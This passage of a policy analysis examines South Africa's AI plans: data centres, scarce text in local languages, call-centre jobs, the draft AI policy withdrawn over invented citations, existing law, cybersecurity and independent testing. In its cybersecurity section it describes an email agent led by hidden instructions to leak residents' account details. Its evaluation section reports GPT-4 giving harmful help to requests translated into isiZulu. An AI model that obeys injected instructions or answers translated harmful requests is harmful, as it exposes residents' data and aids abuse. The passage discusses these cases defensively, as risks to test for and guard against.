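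Each condition makes South Africa a little less attractive to companies that can build elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates is offering a 5,000 MW campus with land and power already arranged. South Africa can probably insist that operators publish their water figures and pay for their connections without losing many investors, since serious operators expect both. Demanding a large quota of free computing would be riskier, especially for a centre whose customers are all abroad.

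The export plan also depends on other countries protecting their data less strictly than South Africa wants to protect its own. Kenya and Nigeria have their own data centres and national ambitions, and they have the same reasons as South Africa to keep sensitive records at home. If they require their banks and hospitals to store data locally, South Africa will lose some of the nearby customers it is best placed to serve.

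## Local AI firms, languages, skills and jobs

Before leaving California, Ramaphosa told reporters that South Africans "refuse to become consumers" of AI and want to help develop it, SAnews reported. That ambition is his third priority. His fourth includes a promise of education, reskilling and lifelong learning for workers, according to Mzekandaba. The two priorities overlap because the same universities and colleges would have to train both the people who build AI systems and the people whose jobs those systems change.

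### What "developing AI" can mean

Training a leading model from scratch takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, billions of dollars and hundreds of specialists. Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 chips at one American site in 2024. Filling one 100 MW data centre with chips would cost nearly 600 times as much as the proposed start-up fund. South Africa can't compete at this level, and the action plan shouldn't be written as if it could.

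Adapting an open model is far cheaper than training one from scratch. A team continues training the model on local text, often adjusting only a small set of added parameters. This takes a few good chips, a handful of engineers and enough text in the right language. South Africa has the engineers and can rent the chips, but it lacks enough text in most of its languages.

A company can also build a product on a foreign model, paying the provider for each use and adding its own knowledge of the customer. *Automatically assessing oral narratives of Afrikaans and isiXhosa children* (2025) describes a system built this way. Speech software transcribes a story told by a four- or five-year-old, Google Translate turns the transcript into English, and an American language model such as GPT-4 scores it. The system identified children who needed help about as well as a human expert. However, transcription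 or translation errors can affect the score, and Google can change its prices at any time.

South Africa is well placed for this kind of work because it has large banks, mines, hospitals and retailers with problems to solve. SAnews reported that Yaseen Khan, a doctor who travelled with the president, runs a company that builds AI tools for doctors, nurses and pharmacists. An American competitor would find his knowledge of South African hospitals harder to copy than his company's software.

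Finally, South Africans can produce data and research that other developers need. This takes speakers, linguists, recording equipment and modest but steady funding. According to SAnews, Ntshavheni called the country's twelve official languages, including South African Sign Language, an asset in developing AI. Few people elsewhere could do this work, but most of the languages still have very little digital text.

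### The shortage of text

In *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026) at the University of Cape Town measured the shortage. They combined eight public collections of text in the eleven official written languages and removed duplicates and low-quality text. They counted tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads.

| Language | Share of people who speak it at home | Tokens for training | Tokens per speaker |
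|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 10.6% | 2,476 million | 389 |
| isiZulu | 24.4% | 320 million | 22 |
| isiXhosa | 16.3% | 152 million | 16 |
| Sesotho | 7.8% | 98 million | 21 |
| Setswana | 8.3% | 10 million | 2 |
| Sepedi | 10.0% | 6.7 million | 1.1 |
| isiNdebele | 1.7% | 0.8 million | 0.8 |

Nearly four in five South Africans speak one of the nine Bantu languages at home, but those languages make up only 16 per cent of the text in the collection. The isiNdebele text would fill a handful of novels. The whole collection, including English and Afrikaans, comes to 3.8 billion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3, an open model from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 9,000 times as many.

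A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token, so its training text needs to include each word in many different sentences. This is harder to achieve for Bantu languages, which pack a lot of grammar into single words. In isiZulu, *ngiyakuthanda* means "I love you" and *asikuthandi* means "we do not love you". Both English sentences contain the word "love", while an isiZulu model has to learn that the two words share the root *-thand-*. It can do so with enough text, but a small amount of text may not include many ordinary forms of a verb.

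Much of what is online is also unusable. Lombard and colleagues kept only 3.5 per cent of the words from one large web collection, compared with 73 per cent from a small government-funded collection. They also tried limiting English and Afrikaans to a quarter of the training text each, to give the other languages more weight. The model did worse, so they went back to using all the text they had.

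### What the local models can do

The Cape Town team used this text to train MzansiLM, a model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training took about 27 hours on four Nvidia A100 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost a little over $200, not counting salaries and all the experiments around the final run.

MzansiLM performs well on narrow tasks. After extra training on turning data into isiXhosa sentences, it scored 20.65 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. Google's mT5-base scored 16.8, and Aya, which is about 100 times the size of MzansiLM, scored 8.9. Another version of MzansiLM scored 78.5 per cent at sorting isiXhosa news by topic.

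MzansiLM is poor at almost everything else. A version trained on many tasks at once scored zero on the same isiXhosa sentence test. MzansiLM also trailed larger models at writing headlines and did little better than guessing on reasoning questions. A model like this might help a municipality send an isiXhosa complaint to the right department, but it could not hold a conversation with the person complaining.

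Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg company, released a language model called InkubaLM in 2024. It covers isiZulu, isiXhosa and three languages from elsewhere in Africa. Lombard and colleagues report that it matched or beat Meta's much larger Llama 3 8B on two tests in African languages.

All these competing foreign models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best foreign models of 2026 may well handle isiXhosa better than any local one. A department should test the newer models before it pays for a South African alternative. Local models would still have some uses, since a small one can run on a cheap computer in a clinic without internet, and what patients say can stay within the clinic.

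Better data would help both local and foreign models, and it costs little. In 2025 the African Next Voices project released about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, with $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation, or under $250 an hour. The South African state already has a great deal of material, including parliamentary speeches, schoolbooks and decades of public radio in every official spoken language, though somebody would have to clear the copyright first. The action plan has room for a target that outsiders could check, such as publishing a set amount of text in Sepedi by a set date.

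### Researchers and their computers

Ntshavheni told SAnews that the AI Institute she launched with the University of Johannesburg and Tshwane University of Technology focuses on the future of work. Much of the country's technical research happens elsewhere. The University of the Witwatersrand opened a machine intelligence institute in 2024, and the universities of Cape Town, Pretoria and Stellenbosch have strong groups in language and speech. A national centre at North-West University collects digital language resources, and Ntshavheni also mentioned earlier language technology work at the University of Limpopo.

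Public computing is weaker. Since 2016, the state's Centre for High Performance Computing in Cape Town has run a supercomputer called Lengau, made up mostly of ordinary processors that suit weather and chemistry simulations. For AI, it has for years offered researchers 30 Nvidia V100 chips, a 2017 design. These are enough for a student project or a small language model, but not for adapting a large model quickly when dozens of other researchers need them too.

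Start-ups face the same shortage and have to pay market prices. Andile Ngcaba compared his proposed fund with India's support for start-ups. The Indian government has arranged access to more than 38,000 chips at a subsidised price of under a dollar an hour. Ngcaba's fund would be much smaller. All of it would just about cover the cost of renting chips for the final training run of V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek put that cost at $5.6 million.

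The fund could do much more for companies that adapt models or run finished ones. Every chatbot answer uses computing, so the bill grows with the number of users, often before the company makes a profit. A subsidy could help a start-up through that period. But founders would be tempted to waste subsidized computing, so the fund should probably pay only part of the bill.

Jon Kornik runs Plentify, an energy company that manages solar panels and batteries in homes. He is exploring whether to put AI computing nodes in homes and businesses. These scattered machines could run small models to answer users' questions, but they would be poorly suited to training large models, because chips working on the same training run have to exchange data constantly and very fast.

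Pelonomi Moiloa, Lelapa's chief executive, welcomed the promises of investment and computing but said that companies also need a strong domestic market and access to contracts, according to SAnews' *Silicon Valley visit inspires SA students, entrepreneurs to drive AI innovation* (2026). She is right, though her company stands to benefit. Cheap chips lower a company's costs but don't bring in customers, and government is the largest potential buyer of software in African languages. A contract for translating clinic messages into isiZulu, open to foreign bidders and judged by isiZulu speakers, would help Lelapa if its product is good, without committing the state to pay for a poor one.

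### South Africans abroad

About 915,000 South Africans were living abroad in 2020, up from roughly 500,000 in 2000, according to United Nations estimates. Official figures don't count AI specialists separately, so the share who leave is unknown. Emigration statistics would also miss the loss of engineers who stay in South Africa but work for foreign companies. These engineers still pay South African tax and may train colleagues or start a company later, so the country loses less than if they had left.

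Ramaphosa said the government would set up a facility through which South Africans with successful technology businesses in Silicon Valley could reconnect with the country, contribute expertise and help to bring in investment. At Stanford he spoke of using their skills, money and networks to support young entrepreneurs, allAfrica reported. He gave no name, budget or host department for the facility, which might be an investment fund, a mentoring scheme or just a way to keep in touch.

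South Africa has already tried registering its skilled emigrants. In 1998 the University of Cape Town and a French research institute created the South African Network of Skills Abroad, which signed up more than 2,000 people in some 60 countries. The network later became inactive. Registering willing emigrants was easier than finding them something useful to do.

A new facility would work better if it began with requests from South Africa. A start-up might need an hour a month with someone who has sold software to American hospitals, or a university might need an outside supervisor for a doctoral student. These requests are small enough for a busy person to accept. Investors need more, including a company worth investing in and confidence that they can take their money out.

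The Constitutional Court has already removed one obstacle for emigrants who want to return. In May 2025 it struck down the rule that South Africans automatically lost their citizenship if they took another nationality without first getting permission, and it restored the citizenship of those who had lost it. An engineer who became American years ago may therefore be able to come home without a visa.

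### 8.6 million people out of work

*GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that official unemployment was 33.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, with 8.6 million people out of work. The economy added 101,000 jobs in the quarter, but the number of unemployed people still rose by 97,000 because the labour force grew by about 198,000. South Africa's unemployment problem began long before AI chatbots and would continue even if AI destroyed no jobs.

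Estimates of how many jobs are exposed to AI vary with the definition of exposure. A job is generally called exposed if AI could do or help with many of its tasks, which may lead to dismissals, higher output or duller work. In 2025 Pawel Gmyrek and colleagues at the International Labour Organization found some exposure to generative AI in 11 per cent of jobs in low-income countries and 34 per cent in high-income ones. South Africa falls between the two. Applied to its roughly 17 million workers, those percentages give a range of 1.9 million to 5.8 million people. The International Monetary Fund, using a broader measure in 2024, estimated that about 40 per cent of jobs in emerging economies were exposed.

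Clerical work is the most exposed to AI and accounts for about one in ten South African jobs. SAnews' *SA to harness the AI revolution for inclusive growth and jobs* (2026) reports that Ramaphosa named customer service and administrative support among the sectors AI is disrupting, along with agriculture, retail and manufacturing.

Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand, who chairs the expert panel on the national AI policy, expects AI to cost "ridiculous numbers of jobs" and says the policy can't yet fully deal with this, according to *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair* (van Rooyen, 2026). He may be right, given how quickly AI systems have learned to carry out whole tasks instead of helping with parts of them. Estimates of how exposed jobs are to AI can't show whether he is right, because they don't predict what employers will do.

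### Call centres

Call centres are the best place to watch for AI's effect on jobs, because they are one of the few South African industries hiring large numbers of young people. Companies serving foreign clients added 26,346 jobs in 2025, the most since 2018, according to *Business services job opportunities on the rise* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Young people filled about 90 per cent of these jobs, and almost half were in the Western Cape.

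A 2021 government plan set a target of 500,000 outsourcing jobs by 2030, counted from the industry's start in 2006. The industry body, BPESA, no longer expects to reach it. Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *BPO sector unlikely to reach 500 000 jobs target* that the total was about 200,000 and that BPESA expects around 150,000 more by 2030. Even this lower forecast looks optimistic, because it requires at least 30,000 new jobs a year, more than the industry added in its record year of 2025, while AI takes over some of the work. BPESA gave the forecast at a briefing it hosted with Nutun, an outsourcing company that hopes to sell an AI debt collector around the world.

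Call-centre hiring can keep growing for a while even as software answers more calls. Industry leaders say that AI is taking the routine calls and leaving people with harder problems that take longer (Whitehead, 2026, *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*). For example, a centre that gets 600 simple calls a day at five minutes each and 400 difficult ones at ten minutes each would have 7,000 minutes of work. If AI took 500 of the simple calls and the difficult ones now lasted twelve minutes, 5,300 minutes would remain. The centre would need about a quarter fewer people unless it won about a third more business.

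South Africa has been winning outsourcing business from Britain and the United States, partly because its workers cost less. But a British company that can automate a call has less reason to send it to Cape Town. *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector* (Militzer, 2026) reports that AI is already challenging older ideas about outsourcing as a source of work for young Africans. New recruits are especially vulnerable because they learn the job by handling simple calls.

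AI can also help beginners. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents, many of them in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. But that assistant, from 2020 and 2021, only advised the agents, while today's systems can handle many conversations alone.

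Ryan Falkenberg, whose company CLEVVA automates contact centres, told Ramaphosa that AI doesn't have to destroy jobs, because human agents can spend more time on complex cases. His argument is most plausible in South African public services, where many people can't get through to anyone. A municipality with a long queue could automate simple questions and still keep all its staff busy, while a private firm with no queue would be more likely to cut staff.

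Naidoo (2026), in *South Africa's AI strategy must be pro-employment*, argues that the country should steer companies towards AI that assists workers. For years the trade department has paid outsourcing firms a grant for jobs that serve foreign clients, and it could support this goal by paying more for jobs that last or that train beginners for difficult work. However, the government can't do much to stop those clients from automating their own calls.

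### What retraining can achieve

Officials tend to answer worries about job losses with promises of skills. Judith Nemadzinga-Tshabalala, the deputy labour minister, said that AI must create jobs and not deepen unemployment (Patel, 2026, *AI must create jobs, not deepen South Africa's unemployment crisis*). Skills were also on the agenda when Ramaphosa visited Microsoft (SAnews, 2026, *President explores deeper AI, technology partnerships with Silicon Valley giants*). In January 2025 Microsoft had promised to train a million South Africans by 2026, but the number of people who complete a course is a poor guide to how many find work.

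The general evidence on retraining is discouraging. David McKenzie, a World Bank economist, reviewed trials of vocational training in developing countries in 2017 and found that for every 100 people offered a place, fewer than three got a job they would not have found anyway. Courses do better when employers help to design them and have vacancies to fill. With a third of South Africa's labour force out of work, a course may also just help one applicant get a job that would have gone to another.

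A World Bank report of August 2026 found that South African technology companies struggle to hire people with skills in programming, networking and online security, even though the country has unemployed graduates, according to allAfrica's *Ramaphosa's R100-Million Technology Plan Raises Hopes for Jobs* (2026). Employers also wanted people who communicate well and solve problems. Training for these jobs makes sense. But AI now writes a good deal of code, so a course that teaches only basic programming could be out of date before its students graduate.

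Certifying young jobseekers' skills has been a cheap way to help them find work in Johannesburg. In a study published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022, Eliana Carranza and colleagues tested jobseekers on skills such as communication and numeracy, and gave some of them certificates to show employers. A few months later, 36 per cent of those with certificates had work, compared with 31 per cent of the others. The certificates helped employers see what applicants could already do.

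Larger employers already pay a levy of 1 per cent of their wage bill, which raises more than R20 billion a year for skills training. The action plan could direct some of this money to training call-centre workers before they lose their jobs, while their employers can still tell them what the harder work requires. The plan should also fund a proper trial of this training, because hardly anyone has tested retraining for jobs that AI has changed.

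### Labour's seat at the table

Cabinet's list of who went to California includes no trade unions, according to SAnews. Ramaphosa said he expected delegations to other parts of the world in the new year to include labour and civil society. Civil society had some presence on this trip, as Thabo Sephuma of the Nelson Mandela Foundation spoke at the president's lunch with entrepreneurs. The plan is due in February, so the government may write the chapter on jobs before unions join a delegation.

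South African unions have fought over automation before. In 2019 the bank workers' union Sasbo called a national strike over job cuts as banks closed branches and moved customers online. It wanted banks to retrain staff instead of dismissing them. The Labour Court blocked the strike on procedural grounds the day before it was due to start.

Paul Mashatile, the deputy president, told the union federation FEDUSA in October that unions must prepare to bargain over workplace data, restructuring and access to retraining, according to SAnews' *Mashatile urges trade unions to be at the forefront of AI* (2026). He also wanted them to represent informal and digital workers. The advice was sensible but left most of the work to the unions. They have some legal support, since an employer who plans dismissals for technological reasons must first consult the affected workers or their union and discuss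 alternatives.

They also have a seat at Nedlac, the statutory council where government, business, labour and community groups negotiate over policy. *Labour Gets a Formal Seat on AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Nedlac took up AI at a summit in September. The law that created the council requires it to consider significant changes to social and economic policy before the government implements them. A national AI action plan arguably qualifies, and the Presidency could send Nedlac the chapter on jobs in January without anyone having to fly.

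## The withdrawn AI policy, legal safeguards and cybersecurity

Ramaphosa's fourth priority covers regulation and cybersecurity as well as retraining workers. The government had tried to settle much of the regulation in a draft national AI policy in April 2026, but Malatsi withdrew it 16 days after his department published it.

### Six invented references

Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March. The communications department published it on 10 April in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, and gave the public until 10 June to comment, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

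On 25 April Brederode and Moser, journalists at the news site News24, reported that some of the research cited in the policy did not exist. At least six of the 67 academic citations were false. The journals were real but had never published the articles. Editors at three of the journals confirmed this to News24, according to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*. Nobody has publicly vouched for the other 61 citations.

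A language model without a search tool predicts a reference word by word, like any other text, so it can easily combine a real scholar's name, a real journal and a title that sounds right. Looking up a title takes about a minute, so one person could have checked the whole list in little more than an hour.

Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. In a statement reproduced by the law firm Fasken in *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, he said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. He also promised "consequence management" for the people responsible for drafting and quality control. He called the episode "a major embarrassment", according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). In September he told Schutters that his side had given the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first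 draft on. Whitehead (2026) reported in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* that this feedback did not cover the references.

The communications department suspended two officials within days. Home affairs also suspended two officials over AI-generated sources in government policy, according to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* (2026). The communications department's internal investigation was still under way in mid-June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The formal notice of withdrawal appeared only on 12 June, two days after the comment period was due to close.

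### What the draft proposed

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' 86-page *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) proposed regulating AI by risk, as the European Union does in its AI Act. The EU bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their general behaviour, and puts strict duties on others, such as software that screens job applicants. Most everyday uses face few duties or none.

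South Africa's draft policy adopted the idea of risk levels but left the rules for later. Its timetable set 2025/26 for finishing the policy and publishing draft rules on unacceptable risks, 2026/27 for issuing guidelines and introducing rules for high-risk uses, and 2027/28 for everything else. The timetable was out of date when the draft was published, because the 2025/26 financial year had ended ten days earlier.

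They were more definite about new institutions:

| Proposed body | Its job | Existing institutions with related work |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission or Office | Coordinate policy and its implementation | Communications department, ministers' committee on digital transformation |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce standards on bias, privacy and fairness | Human Rights Commission, Information Regulator |
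| AI Regulatory Authority | Audit and certify AI systems | Information Regulator, communications regulator |
| AI Ombudsperson | Hear challenges to decisions made with AI | Information Regulator, Public Protector |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people when liability is unclear | The courts |

The draft also included a National AI Safety Institute. The law firm Bowmans noted that existing regulators would keep a role alongside the new bodies. ITWeb Brainstorm's *South Africa’s AI policy breakthrough falls flat* reported that critics complained about this overlap. The criticism was fair, because a person refused a loan by an AI system could have complained to the ombudsperson, the ethics board or the Information Regulator, and each could have referred the complaint to another. The drafters also had not found money for the new bodies, since they scheduled both the design and the funding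 for 2026/27.

The most unusual idea was the insurance fund, which would have compensated people harmed by AI when liability was hard to determine. Suppose a province buys a system that sorts patients by urgency, and it puts a seriously ill patient at the back of the queue. If an American company made the underlying model, a South African firm adapted it and hospital staff entered the data, each party can blame the others. According to the law firm Deneys, the drafters modelled the fund on the Road Accident Fund, which pays accident victims from a levy on fuel.

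That is a worrying model, because the Road Accident Fund's liabilities have exceeded its assets for many years. The fuel levy has some logic, since people who drive more buy more fuel and cause more accidents. AI has no equivalent that is easy to tax, and South Africans buy much of it from abroad. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) asks who would pay into the fund and how it would calculate compensation. The law firm presumes taxpayers would pay.

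DLA Piper also thought the draft would disappoint AI developers, because it treated AI mainly as something to govern and gave little guidance on supporting local companies that build models. The drafters did propose tax breaks, grants and subsidies, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), but they did not specify amounts.

Some of the draft's content has survived its withdrawal. It named education, healthcare and agriculture as critical sectors, with public administration as a means of reaching them. Ramaphosa listed the same four areas in the same order in November and added service delivery. Fasken expects the next draft to keep the same general direction because the department's August 2024 policy framework, on which the first draft relied, still stands.

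### A redraft that keeps slipping

Malatsi told Parliament in May that his department had begun bringing in academics, as well as experts on AI and governance, Mzekandaba reported. When Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, Ntshavheni said the new version should set national standards on the ethical use of AI, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026).

In June the department planned to take the new draft to Cabinet by November and open it for comment in January, according to ITWeb. By late October both dates had slipped: the drafting team was working towards a 30 November deadline, but the draft was due to reach Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment after that, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. The text stays private until Cabinet approves it for comment, according to Whitehead (2026) in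 *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the team met its November deadline. Members of Parliament know little more, because the officials rewriting the policy said they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026).

On 23 November Mzekandaba reported that the department still aimed to finalise the policy in the 2026/27 financial year, which ends on 31 March 2027. It is very unlikely to meet that deadline if the draft only reaches Cabinet in March. Last time, the department published the draft 16 days after Cabinet approved it and gave the public about two months to respond. On the same schedule, a draft approved on 31 March would be open for comment until mid-June. Officials would then have to read the submissions, revise the text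 and return to Cabinet, so late 2027 seems a more realistic date for a final policy.

Ramaphosa's action plan is due on 18 February, almost six weeks before the policy's official target date and about four months before the comment period would probably close. Unless one of these dates changes, the government will set targets for using AI before the public has seen the new draft of the policy meant to govern it.

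### The laws that already apply

South Africa has no AI Act, but existing laws still apply to companies and departments that use AI. The most directly relevant is the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA). Section 71 restricts fully automated decisions based on profiling a person, for example by judging her creditworthiness, health or performance at work. It applies if the decision has legal consequences for her or affects her substantially.

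The Act allows exceptions. A lender may let software decide on a loan application if the applicant gets what she asked for or the lender protects her interests in other ways. In the second case, the lender must let her respond to the decision and give her enough information about its logic to do so. The Information Regulator enforces the Act and can fine offenders up to R10 million.

Section 71 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a clerk glances at the software's recommendation and clicks "refuse", the lender can argue that a human decided. South African courts have hardly tested this argument. People dealing with the state have more protection, because the Constitution entitles them to lawful, reasonable and fair administrative decisions, and to written reasons if a decision harms their rights.

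The Consumer Protection Act of 2008 helps with some of the cases that the insurance fund was meant to cover. It counts software as goods and makes producers and sellers liable for physical harm or property damage caused by defective goods, even if they were not negligent. Someone wrongly refused a loan could not use this rule, because the loss is purely financial.

The Cybercrimes Act of 2020 criminalises hacking, data theft, online extortion and computer fraud, whether or not the offender used AI. It also bans sharing intimate images of people without their consent, including simulated images, so it covers sexual deepfakes of real people.

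None of these laws would require a company to test a general AI model before releasing it in South Africa. Suppose a developer publishes a model without checking how well it can break into computers, and a criminal then uses it to attack a hospital and steal patient records. The criminal has broken the Cybercrimes Act, but the developer probably hasn't, because the Act punishes people who supply hacking tools only if they intend them for crime. POPIA would require the hospital to report the theft, but it has no rule on testing the model. In April, the department's drafters acknowledged that the country lacked laws and institutions designed for risks specific to AI.

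### Guidelines, a policy or an Act

In San Jose, Ntshavheni left open whether the government would choose guidelines or a policy framework. She wanted safeguards that protect users but leave investors and innovators room to develop new technology, SAnews reported. Under the April draft, guidelines would follow the policy and fill in its details, but she seemed to be treating them as a possible substitute for it.

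Guidelines would be faster, since a department can write them in a few months and change them when the technology changes. But making compliance compulsory, as she wants, would be harder. Guidelines and policies, like the president's order, cannot by themselves impose new duties on private companies. The Supreme Court of Appeal held in 2001 that policy cannot override or amend legislation. A company that ignored AI guidelines would face no penalty unless an existing law made them binding.

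The Information Regulator can issue codes of conduct under POPIA, and breaking one counts as breaking the Act. A code on AI in credit scoring, for instance, could define how much human review a lender must provide. The state can also write requirements into contracts with its software suppliers and instruct its own officials. Together, these measures would cover most of the AI uses that Ramaphosa wants to introduce quickly, with no need for a new statute.

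They would not cover a developer that neither sells to the state nor processes personal information in South Africa. Covering such developers would require an Act, and in November the parliamentary committee was weighing a proposal for one, according to TechCentral. An Act would have more force, but experience with POPIA suggests a long wait. The president signed that law in 2013, and the Information Regulator could not enforce most of it until July 2021.

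### Whether to act before the rules are ready

The strongest reason to start before the national AI policy is final is that many useful projects need no new rules, and waiting could take most of 2027. Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis already has to comply with medical and privacy law, and an AI policy would probably add little. Trials would also show the people writing the rules what goes wrong in practice. DLA Piper similarly argues that flexible regulation can give regulators early experience of new uses, but it can also let ethical and security risks go unnoticed.

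People who want the rules settled first can cite the pandemic grant, whose automated checks ran for years before a court ruled on them. A department that signs a five-year contract in March 2027 may also find at the end of that year that the policy requires records its system does not keep, and the supplier can set its own price for adding them.

The action plan could also settle questions before the public has had a chance to discuss them. If it contains detailed safeguards in February, officials will be reluctant to change them in June in response to a comment from a patients' group or a small software company.

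The government does not have to choose one order for everything. Departments could go ahead with tools that translate leaflets, find potholes in photographs or help officials search their own files, because mistakes are usually cheap and easy to correct. Systems that help to decide who gets money, medical treatment or a visit from the police should wait for the policy, or start only under interim conditions. These could fit on a page:

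- the department publishes what the system does and who is responsible for it;
- an official with the time and authority to overrule the system reviews each adverse decision;
- the person affected can submit new evidence;
- the contract lets the state change or end the system when the policy is final.

The Presidency could put these conditions in the action plan and say explicitly that Malatsi's policy will replace them.

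### Attacks on laboratories, ports and courts

Cybersecurity is less controversial than regulation and arguably more urgent. In June 2024 attackers broke into the National Health Laboratory Service, which tests samples for public hospitals and clinics serving about 80 per cent of the population. They deleted parts of its systems, including backups. The laboratories could still run tests but could not send the results electronically, so staff phoned doctors with urgent results. In January 2025 an attack on the South African Weather Service disrupted its forecasts for pilots and ships. That July the National Treasury found malicious software on a website it uses for reporting on infrastructure projects.

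Earlier attacks did wider economic damage. In July 2021, criminals got into Transnet's systems, and for days the company could not run its container terminals normally. The justice department lost access to its systems that September, which delayed child maintenance payments and court work.

The justice department's case reveals the most about the state's capacity because the Information Regulator investigated it. The department had let its licences for antivirus, intrusion detection and security monitoring software lapse in 2020, so the attacker did not need unusual skill to get in. The regulator ordered the department to renew the licences, then fined it R5 million in 2023 for failing to comply.

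Responsibility for cybersecurity is split among four state bodies. The communications department runs a Cybersecurity Hub for companies and the public, the State Security Agency has a response team for government systems, the police investigate crimes, and the State Information Technology Agency manages many of the state's networks. A hospital laboratory hit by a cyberattack might need help from all four.

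Since June 2025 banks and insurers have had to meet detailed cybersecurity standards set by the financial regulators, but no general law imposes equally detailed standards on ports, power stations and public laboratories. The bill that became the Cybercrimes Act had chapters on protecting critical computer systems, but the justice department removed them in 2018. The Critical Infrastructure Protection Act of 2019 deals mainly with physical security, such as guards and fences.

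### Faster attacks in late 2026

AI has made these weaknesses more dangerous. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The FBI warned on 5 December that such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

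The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is encouraging for a country that can't afford the most advanced defences, but only if its departments keep up with routine maintenance, which faster attacks make harder. If a department installs security updates every 30 days, a newly announced flaw will stay open for 15 days on average. The department is usually safe if attackers need a month to exploit the flaw, but if AI lets them do so in a day, it is exposed for about two weeks each time.

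The action plan could therefore do more good with a few basic security targets than with a national AI defence system. It could require departments to fix critical flaws within days, keep backups that an intruder cannot reach from the network, and practise restoring their systems. The Auditor-General already checks departments' computer controls and could test whether they do these things.

New AI tools also need protection. An AI agent that answers a municipality's email might read a message containing hidden instructions to send back other residents' account details. If the agent has access to those details, it may send them. Training reduces this risk but does not remove it, so it is safest to limit what the agent can open and have a person approve sensitive actions.

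Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' product and technology chief, told Ramaphosa that security had sometimes lagged adoption by several years in earlier technological revolutions, SAnews reported. He saw a chance to do better with AI. The history supports him, though his company sells security products and so has an interest in making this argument. If the company shares its knowledge, as Ramaphosa asked, the most useful arrangement would train the staff who defend hospitals and ports, and leave the state able to change suppliers later.

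### What independent evaluation would take

In his newsletter, quoted by SAnews, Ramaphosa referred to "independent evaluation", which means that someone other than the developer tests what a system can do, how often it fails and whether people can get around its safeguards. The phrase did not commit the government to anything specific.

Testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, is expensive and needs the developer's cooperation. It requires specialists, secure storage for alarming results, and often access to a non-public version of the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has done this work since 2023 with a large budget and mostly voluntary cooperation from companies. South Africa is a small market for American and Chinese developers and has little power to demand the same access.

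It would do better to test what foreign institutes are likely to miss. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into several languages and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The model gave harmful help less than 1 per cent of the time in English and 53 per cent of the time in isiZulu. Newer models may well have closed the gap, but somebody has to check, and South Africa has millions of people who can read answers in isiZulu.

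Computing for such a test would be cheap. An evaluator could put 1,000 questions to a model in each of the eleven official written languages. If each of the 11,000 answers took 1,000 tokens, generating them would cost $550 even at a high price of $50 per million tokens. Reading the answers would cost more. At three minutes each, it would take 550 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work shared among speakers of the eleven languages. The state could repeat the test whenever a department wanted to buy a new model.

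Departments would also need tests of the finished product. A model that answers medical questions well in English may fail when a clinic connects it to incomplete records and patients mix isiXhosa with English. The evaluators should use real examples, with names removed, and compare the system's work with that of the staff who do the job now. Britain's institute has released its testing software for free, so South Africans would not have to build everything from scratch.

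The evaluators must be independent of the buyer as well as the seller. The team in the Presidency will want its projects to succeed, and the communications department is still rebuilding its credibility after the invented references. The Next Web asked whether a department that could not check its own bibliography could evaluate AI systems. The question is a little unfair, because checking references takes care rather than technical skill, but evaluators need care too. A university group or the state's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research could do the testing under a contract that lets it publish unfavourable results.

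The government could forbid departments to use an AI system for serious decisions about people until it has passed an independent test. Publishing test results alone would not stop a department from buying a system that had failed. The government could apply this rule to its own purchases without waiting for an AI Act. Kenya, but not South Africa, was a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. If South Africa joined, its evaluators could share results from tests in African languages in exchange for findings from countries with better access to the models.

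## Who has promised money, and how much

Only one person has publicly offered a specific sum towards the president's plans. On 18 November, Andile Ngcaba said he would contribute R25 million, a quarter of a proposed R100 million fund for AI start-ups. As of 5 December, nobody appears to have pledged the other R75 million. The national government has not committed R100 million, although several headlines gave that impression.

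### One offer, with a condition

At President Ramaphosa's lunch with entrepreneurs, Ngcaba told him, "I will put 25% into a R100 million start-up fund," SAnews reported. He challenged the development finance institutions to join him and said that if they did, "we will commit that here and now".

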